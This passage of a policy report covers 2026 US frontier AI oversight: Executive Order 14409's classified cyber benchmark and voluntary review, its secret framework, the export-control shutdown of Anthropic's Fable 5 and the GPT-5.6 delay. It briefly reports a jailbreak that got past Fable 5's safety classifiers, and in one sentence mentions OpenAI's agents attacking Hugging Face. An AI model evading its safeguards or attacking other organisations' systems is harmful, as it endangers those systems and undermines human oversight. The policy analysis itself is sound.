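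The Act has the least force over models that are not offered in Europe, because its rules apply to foreign companies only if they put a model on the EU market. When Anthropic held Mythos back from general release, it offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that the Commission still had to negotiate for access to American models in July. Such a model could still be used to attack European hospitals and power companies. To protect them, the Commission depends on the developer's cooperation or on the American government, and it can fine neither under the Act if the model never enters the European market.

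## Executive Order 14409: a classified benchmark and a voluntary 30-day review

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. Its main instrument is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, uses a classified benchmark to identify models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers of those models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners. The order does not require developers to take part or to wait for an answer.

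### From "proven safe" to a voluntary order

Trump began his second term by promising to free AI from government constraints. Fifteen months later, on May 5, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that his White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Officials felt they had to act because Mythos and similar models could find security flaws so quickly. Hassett made his comparison with FDA drugs the next day. Taken literally, "proven safe" meant that developers would have to prove their models safe and get clearance before releasing them.

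The White House soon backed away from that idea. E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* reported that on May 19 officials described to the industry a draft that made review voluntary. The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days. Companies wanted about 14 days, according to CNN reporting relayed by NewKerala (2026). OpenAI reportedly supported the order (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

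Trump planned to sign the order on May 21 but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters that parts of it would get in the way of America's lead over China. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which printed a leaked copy of the draft, relays two other explanations. One is that some heads of AI companies could not attend. The other is that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had argued to Trump the night before that companies were already cooperating and that reviews could slow them down. Sacks also feared that a voluntary framework would someday become mandatory. Other allies wanted Trump to sign, including Steve Bannon and more than 60 conservative leaders, who had sent him a letter calling for more oversight.

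The order that Trump signed 12 days later was very similar. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, found only two notable differences, both in section 3. The important one was the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. A 90-day review would take up 20 to 30 percent of the useful life of a model that stays current for 10 to 15 months, while a 30-day review would take up 7 to 10 percent.

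Accounts differ on whether the clause against licensing was a late concession to the industry. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) says it was added after the canceled signing, but section 3(c) of the leaked draft already contains the clause and matches the signed version word for word. Gizmodo quoted the clause in May and wondered why Trump had balked at a plainly voluntary program.

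### What section 3 provides

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until August 1, to develop a benchmark and a framework for early access. They had to consult officials including the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, and the director of NIST. The order gives no role to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Axios' *AI+ Government* points out that CAISI had been testing models since the Biden administration. CAISI had also just announced new testing agreements, but had to remove the announcement while the White House worked on the order.

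The benchmark is a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The agencies use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials. It is not entirely clear whether "such a determination" means setting the threshold, designating each model, or both, though most readers assume both. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn its model's result without seeing the test.

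A model with no unusual hacking ability would not be a covered frontier model, even if it could help someone make a pathogen or deceived its testers. The order therefore covers only one of the three main harms in the debate over frontier AI, though testers can measure that one best.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can do three things:

- **Ask about coverage.** It can work with the government to find out whether a model still in development meets the definition.
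- **Give early access.** It can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
- **Choose trusted partners.** It can work with the government to select organizations that will get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days run up to the date when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", as Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains. Many reports misstate this. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, for instance, describes access up to 30 days before a company releases a model. If a developer gives the government a model on March 1 and trusted partners on March 31, and the partners then spend two months patching their systems, the public gets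 the model at the end of May, three months after the government. The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners can have a model before the public does.

This sequence gives defenders a head start, which a license alone would not. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A small hospital would probably need this help because it lacks the security teams that large software companies already have to use a model like Mythos.

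The order's text answers the five basic questions about any review scheme as follows.

| Question | Answer in the order |
|---|---|
| What triggers review? | A classified threshold of cyber capability |
| Who tests? | The federal government, though the order names no testing laboratory |
| Who decides on release? | The developer |
| What if the government does not respond? | The developer can go ahead |
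| What if a developer refuses to take part? | The order contains no penalty |

### What the clause against licensing rules out

Section 3(c) provides that "nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. An official therefore cannot cite section 3 as the legal basis for a license, but the clause does not prevent the government from requiring one under another law. Just Security describes the order as slamming the door on an FDA for AI, but the text is narrower than that.

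Section 5 makes this explicit by preserving any authority that a law has already granted to a department or agency. In June, the government used one of those powers, export controls, against Anthropic's Fable 5 model. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions that the government might also use the Defense Production Act to compel companies to comply. It also notes that an executive order can create a licensing regime only if it enforces powers that a law already provides. Section 3(c) therefore adds little legal protection, since section 3 probably could not have created a license without it.

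Developers would also have difficulty enforcing the clause, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. A company could not sue merely because officials had ignored section 3(c). The clause covers only mandatory requirements, not informal pressure. A president can replace the order at any time, and Congress can pass a licensing law regardless of it. The clause is evidence of what the White House wanted in June 2026, but it does not resolve Sacks's worry that voluntary review would become compulsory.

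*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, suggested that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access, even though the review is voluntary. A company might allow for this because it wants the government's help finding flaws, or because it fears what officials could do under other laws. The text of the order cannot show which motive matters more.

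### The unpublished framework

On August 3, the White House announced that it had completed the framework on time but would not disclose the contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Officials presented the final version to companies the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) later reported that they did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so participants had to rely largely on memory.

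Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. It calls for secure storage, limits on which employees can access a model during the review, and detailed logs of who does. Officials from various parts of the administration take part. The officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, presumably because an early version might perform quite differently from the released one. Testing a nearly finished model is more informative but leaves less time to fix any problems.

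The reported exclusion of open models is a significant gap. The order itself does not distinguish between open and closed models, and it defines a covered frontier model by cyber capability alone. Since open models follow the frontier closely, one with the same hacking ability as a covered closed model could appear a few months later without any review. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on August 5 that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

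The framework also has no procedure for companies to report incidents publicly, according to Axios. The omission stood out more because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks before the White House finished its work. Other developers could learn from a public report on such an attack what had gone wrong.

CBS News found on September 10 that the framework was still secret and that the White House had not indicated when it might publish it. Sam Altman had told Axios that OpenAI submitted its Astra model for the voluntary review and that the process was "productive", but he gave no details of the tests. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place. As with China's filing system, outsiders therefore cannot count false approvals or false refusals.

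### What a lawsuit has revealed

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) in August and sued on September 1. Allen (2026) objected in the group's announcement of the lawsuit, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products. That claim goes beyond what the order provides, but nobody outside the process can check it against the framework.

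The government replied on October 30 that it would withhold all 60 pages it had found, despite having reached an agreement with the group in September, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. But it had to supply an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes.

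| Withheld records | Pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | May 24 |
| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 |

The index is the most informative official disclosure so far. It confirms that the framework exists and is short. It also shows that, more than a month before the framework was finished, the government was telling developers which trusted partners it had cleared. The government says it withheld those messages because the names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. This suggests that joint selection roughly consists of a developer submitting the customers it has in mind and officials telling it which ones are cleared. If so, the government has considerable influence over who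 gets a model early, even though it has no formal veto over general release.

The government withheld the framework partly under the FOIA exemption for national security, which applies only to properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with Constantin's August report that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Officials may have classified the framework later, or Constantin's report may have been wrong. The government also claimed an exemption for internal deliberations and legal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

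The government identified the May 24 draft order as the record covering the framework's legal authority, so the legal reasoning behind the framework is secret too. This doesn't matter much as long as the framework is truly voluntary, because officials need little authority to ask a company for early access, though they would need much clearer authority to make it wait.

By early December, the White House had apparently still not published the framework. Officials met several leading AI companies on December 3, but the meeting was about deadlines under a separate accord the companies had signed in September, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

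In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI, Britain's testing institute, until American tests were complete. In the account relayed by Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a senior official called this the policy for every new frontier model. This fits the order, which gives the US government access before other trusted partners. But UK AISI is one of the best-funded government testers in the world, so keeping it out may mean that fewer experts examine a model before release. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra before release, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1.

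### Secret standards and outside checks

The NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the expertise to catch the agency's mistakes. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models against the standard. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

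The FDA also combines the two roles, but drug companies can read its guidance and ask for a hearing. An outside assessor would therefore be more valuable for the NSA's benchmark, which the public cannot see. The centers would be less independent of the government than of the developers, because federal agencies sponsor them. They could catch technical errors, but might hesitate to challenge a decision their sponsor strongly favored.

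De Mooy mainly objects that a developer cannot predict whether its model will be covered. She points to export controls, under which the government has long published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its assessment methods secret. The government could do much the same for AI, without revealing the test questions, by naming the kinds of hacking ability that trigger review and publishing a simple initial screen based on computation or capability.

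De Mooy also wants a maximum review period, written reasons for each decision, a way to appeal and annual statistics. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. The order's text already gives developers that freedom, but she is concerned that practice had diverged from it. By early August, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to approved organizations for two weeks, and nobody had published rules on when such a period began or how it could end.

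Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and the fact that the framework is still changing. There is a good reason to hide the benchmark itself, because if the NSA published its tasks, developers could train their models on them and foreign intelligence services would learn which attacks worried American officials. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but told The Daily Signal that there was none "to hide how the program works".

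Semafor's *View* defends the secrecy differently, arguing that there is not much to hide yet. It argues that private companies know more about AI safety than the government does, and that nobody can really certify a model as safe. The practical value of early access, it says, is a head start for the government on new hacking abilities, some of which it may want to keep secret. This is a sensible account of what a 30-day review can achieve, but it justifies keeping the findings secret much better than hiding a seven-page description of the procedure. Publishing that description would do little harm if it lacks substance.

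The secrecy harms smaller developers more immediately. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. The largest companies had commented on a draft and knew what to prepare for. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. Sources told Axios that many small companies with less advanced models would probably not be covered, so the harm should not be exaggerated. But a company catching up with the leaders needs to know the rules before it reaches the threshold.

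It is unclear whether the government has enough people to do the work. The NSA has long experience in offensive hacking, but its capacity to test AI models is secret. CAISI, the most visible source of civilian expertise, has a budget of only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, an Associated Press report carried by N+ in November, found that the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had also asked it to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement could bring the center more attention and money, but critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress its findings.

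### Whether a benchmark prepares the way for a license

Just Security criticizes the White House for ordering the foundation of a mandatory regime without making the regime mandatory. One of the strongest objections to pre-clearance has been that nobody can measure whether a model is dangerous. Just Security argues that measurement is much less of a problem in cybersecurity. Testers can give a model software with a known flaw and see whether the model finds and exploits it. If the NSA can turn such tests into a reliable threshold, the choice between voluntary and mandatory review becomes political rather than technical.

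This argument is persuasive about a model's ability but less so about its danger. Even with a reliable hacking test, officials must still decide how much skill is too much and whether safeguards make release acceptable. Those judgments depend on who would use the model and how quickly defenders could act.

A threshold that works for inviting developers to a voluntary review may also be too crude for licensing. As with the EU's compute threshold, a mistaken designation does little harm while the developer can still release the model. Under pre-clearance, a developer would probably challenge a refusal in court. A judge could examine the classified evidence in private, but customers and independent researchers could not check it. A licensing authority would need a benchmark it could defend to more people than the NSA has to convince now.

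The threshold would also need frequent revision. If it stayed fixed while models improved, every new leading model would eventually exceed it, followed by many cheaper ones. Under a voluntary scheme, the NSA could invite only the developers that interested it most, but a licensing authority would have to review every model above the threshold or explain why some could go ahead without a license.

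Even so, the order makes a future license easier to introduce. Officials are learning how to test models securely, developers are getting used to handing them over, and Congress can adopt an existing procedure. Carpenter and Ezell described a similar progression in drug law. Sacks feared that the order would make licensing more likely, and Just Security welcomes that prospect.

Early signs suggest that lawmakers will build on the order. On November 10, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill under which the NSA would review covered models before release, normally within 30 days. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to take part and could generally release a model only if they followed the agency's recommendations. The bill would also extend the review to chemical, biological and radiological weapons,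 for which the order provides no benchmark.

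## The Fable 5 shutdown and the GPT-5.6 delay

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic withdrew them worldwide. Two weeks later, OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from the public at the government's request. Officials did not finish the voluntary framework until the start of August, so neither company had an agreed procedure to follow.

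| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department requires a license for foreign nationals' access, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| June 26 | The department lets approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| June 30 | The department withdraws the controls |
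| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |
| July 7–8 | Axios reports that the administration has given OpenAI a green light |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

Accounts differ on whether the shutdown lasted 18 or 19 days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls lasted 18 days, from June 12 to June 30. Customers got Fable 5 back on July 1, 19 days after they lost it.

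### How a ban on foreign users shut out everyone

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests that could help a hacker. A jailbreak is a method of getting around such safeguards, and one that defeated all of Fable 5's would give the public the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

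The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a license before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States, and made no exception for Anthropic's own staff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

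Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the letter did not forbid Americans to use them, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. With a few days' notice, it might have kept serving customers whose status it could confirm. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data, according to an analysis carried by Mondaq (2026). Another such order might therefore not require a complete shutdown.

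### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a license for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

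Officials had never used these powers this way. Mayer Brown explains that the department had not previously treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also told companies that letting customers use software over the internet was not an export. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. Congress was already considering a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors did not think existing law covered it.

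Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a customer sees only the model's answers, never its weights or source code. The government could reply that a rival can ask a model a massive number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. But under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) is not an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably does not make a chatbot's answers an export either. The department had a better case for restricting foreign employees who worked with the weights, because the weights are the technology itself.

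On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of going to court.

### Was the emergency action justified?

The letter did not explain the danger. RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) cites reports that Amazon had told the administration about a jailbreak, which raised concern in the White House about China's access to Mythos 5. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

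Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, a task he attributed to CAISI. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export license applications, but they did not have to approve the letter.

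Officials had a reasonable case for acting first and explaining later. If they believed that a jailbreak gave strangers Mythos-level hacking skills, waiting for a review by several departments could have given foreign intelligence services time to use the jailbreak. A detailed public explanation might have helped them find the technique. Mayer Brown also sees a factual basis for the department's fear of misuse by foreign military intelligence, given what was publicly known about the models' offensive abilities.

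The public technical evidence is much less alarming. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If these results are correct, attackers could still get everything in the report from other models after the shutdown.

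Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and Rasser notes that the public still does not know whether a third party checked Amazon's claims. But Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony unless CAISI thought the safeguards were strong but still considered the remaining risk too high.

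Even if the danger was real, a ban on foreign nationals was a poor way to address it. If Anthropic had been able to keep Fable 5 online, an American criminal could legally have kept using it. The actual shutdown also took the models away from people defending computer networks. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected for that reason. The government could have asked Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to an older model until it fixed the problem. Anthropic already does this with requests that its new classifier blocks.

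### The terms for lifting the controls

The department relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26, it exempted a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees, from the license requirement for Mythos 5. It also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed offline while Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

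The letter of June 30 withdrew the license requirement for both models. Baran reports that Lutnick based the decision on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. The department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

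Anthropic's public commitments after the shutdown were more specific. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised to give officials early access to the model and its safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff to work with government testers and to provide computing power for the testers' research. The government could still threaten to impose a new license requirement.

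### The request to delay GPT-5.6

Anthropic's models were still offline when the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model first.

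OpenAI agreed, but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, did not reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's own framework for dangerous capabilities. It found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model.

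Customers needed government clearance to join the preview. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared their names with officials, who gave feedback. Meanwhile, CAISI ran more tests, although the executive order had given it no role. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, who stayed there to answer questions.

On July 7, a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a wide release. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. But OpenAI also said it had received a green light, according to *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026). Both accounts could be accurate if officials had only dropped their request for a limited release.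 Either way, OpenAI waited until officials were satisfied.

Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its discussions with the government, but he did not describe them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the delay made the model safer. The delay lasted 13 days from June 26, when OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone. That is less than half the 30 days in the executive order. Altman expected the process to go more smoothly next time.

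### GPT-6 Astra and later models

The gradual rollout of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major release, is less clear evidence of government control because OpenAI had its own reasons for it. After deciding that the model could reach the Critical level, OpenAI chose to slow the release to add safety testing. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the release began on September 3 with a limited set of organizations and that OpenAI planned to include paying ChatGPT customers within days. Altman has confirmed that OpenAI submitted Astra for voluntary review, but not whether it waited for officials to approve the release.

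It is also unclear whether officials reviewed Google's Gemini 4 Argon before Google announced it in September. The government sent developers messages about trusted partners until September 17, so the clearing of early users seems to have continued after the GPT-5.6 preview. The reported request to keep new models from UK AISI until American tests were finished also suggests that officials expected to test later models. Neither the messages nor the request shows that any later release had to wait for permission.

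### Is this de facto licensing?

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has made the fullest case that the Trump administration has created a de facto licensing system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), he argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but thinks that together the steps amount to one. He repeated the charge in an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

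The two episodes differ on the main features of a license.

| Feature | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A license requirement for foreign users, imposed on one company | No published rule |
| Decision | Letters from the commerce secretary | A reported green light, which the White House disputes |
| Sanction | Criminal and civil penalties | No stated penalty, but Anthropic's recent experience as a warning |
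| Appeal | A lawsuit, filed by a customer | No formal decision to appeal |

The controls on Fable 5 were a formal license requirement, the kind of legal prohibition that Guha and colleagues call licensing, so "de facto" is the wrong term for them. But they covered only foreign access to one company's existing models, so they were much narrower than a general requirement to license frontier model releases.

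The GPT-5.6 delay does not meet that definition, because no known rule prohibited OpenAI from releasing the model on June 26. It does fit the description of de facto licensing, because OpenAI waited anyway. OpenAI called its decision voluntary, but made it two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market.

Kessler's testimony connects the two cases. When a Democratic congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. He meant companies that did not follow the pathway in the June order. This is good evidence for Conner's argument, because Kessler was in charge of the controls and presented them as a reason to join a voluntary scheme. Section 3(c) of the order, which disclaims any licensing requirement, does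 not remove that threat.

Conner goes too far when he suggests that the administration was punishing companies for refusing its requests. Anthropic says it worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release, and it could not have refused to join a framework that did not exist yet. Its cooperation gave it no protection. A formal license would have been more predictable, since the company would have known what it was allowed to do and on what grounds the government could revoke that permission.

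"System" is also a strong word for two interventions within a month. "De facto licensing" fairly describes the GPT-5.6 release, but the evidence from the autumn is too limited to show that every leading developer now waits for approval.

### Why people who disagree about regulation agree on this

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes making AI developers get approval before release. But Londoño (2026), writing for the institute in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, argues that an FDA-style agency for AI would at least have to follow a law passed by Congress, give public reasons and allow appeals. He says the administration has created a licensing system without these protections.

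Londoño mainly fears that officials will retaliate against companies they dislike. He considers the danger especially high for AI because people use it to produce speech, so an official who can delay a model can also pressure the company over the model's output. Conner wants more regulation but shares this concern. He imagines the government secretly demanding changes to a model's political content, or giving one party's national committee early access before an election. Neither writer shows that officials did anything like this with Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

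The administration and Anthropic were openly hostile to each other, however. In March, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk after it sought limits on how the military used its models. Rasser recalls that a senior Pentagon official had also called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". OpenAI had to limit its release too, even though it had signed its own contract with the Pentagon, which is some evidence against retaliation. But the administration threatened Anthropic with prosecution, while it only made a request of OpenAI. It could have done so out of a grudge, or because Fable 5 was already in public use. If the criteria were published, outsiders could check whether officials treated similar models alike.

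Rasser worries that the government took one technology company's word over another's without a trusted way to check it. His argument does not depend on retaliation. A common objection to an AI agency is that the companies it regulates would capture it, meaning they would bend it to their own interests. Rasser replies that a system is already captured if a private company's unverified claim can shut down another company's product.

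Some members of Congress have similar concerns. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. At the same hearing, Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

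The critics want different laws. Londoño would limit government action to significant risks and leave much of the work to industry. Conner is willing to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Rasser wants a permanent review agency with a range of emergency measures short of a shutdown. De Mooy's proposals include a deadline for each review. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Several bills in Congress would limit the government's power to block a model.

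These limits can still allow quick action. A law could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to give the developer written reasons within a few days and get a judge's approval to extend the suspension. Under such a law, officials could still have acted on the evening of June 12, but they would have had to show a judge their evidence well before June 30.

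## How companies have kept voluntary commitments

The pressure officials put on Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 was unusual. Most of what American developers do before a release depends on promises they can withdraw without a legal penalty. The leading developers have generally agreed to let the government test their models, but it is harder to establish whether they do everything they promised, because few of the promises require them to publish evidence.

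### Who gives testers early access

OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in August 2024 with the American institute that later became CAISI. Both companies have since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed agreements on May 5, 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model itself can do. Some tests can take place in classified facilities.

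By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not say how many took place before release or which developers they involved. The total does not show that CAISI evaluates every leading model. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the five companies as every major frontier laboratory in the country, which leaves out Meta.

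CAISI has been less stable than its list of partners. It has no permanent legal standing, and in the spring the administration pushed out one director, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, after four days. His successor announced the May agreements, but by November the center again had no permanent head.

UK AISI also depends on voluntary access. It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a parliamentary committee complained in 2024 that the institute could not get certain models, despite an agreement at the international AI summit of November 2023. The committee wanted the government to name the developers that had refused. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given access to their latest models before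 release. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister declined to give a "running commentary". Without a list of which developers have given access, the public can't tell which have kept their commitments.

The best-documented gap is Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, released to selected partners on September 1, 2026. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* reports a claim that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's complaint two years earlier. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* claims more narrowly that the institute had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The institute's director told Parliament that Anthropic had given no organization outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1.

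Later that month, a British official confirmed that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the institute, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration has apparently since dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that developers could again share models with the institute before release.

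Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded from the Mythos 5.1 case that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth", and he wants mandatory testing. But the case is a weak argument for a British law. Like the EU's AI Act, a rule on models sold in Britain would not have applied to a model that nobody there could buy. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Britain's AI minister has defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation.

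### What early access has changed

Access is of little use if testers get it too late to use it. NIST's announcement sets no minimum period, so a developer that delivered a model two days before launch might still be keeping its agreement. Few dates are public, which makes it hard to judge how much time testers usually get. One exception is GPT-5.6, whose limited preview gave CAISI 13 days for further tests.

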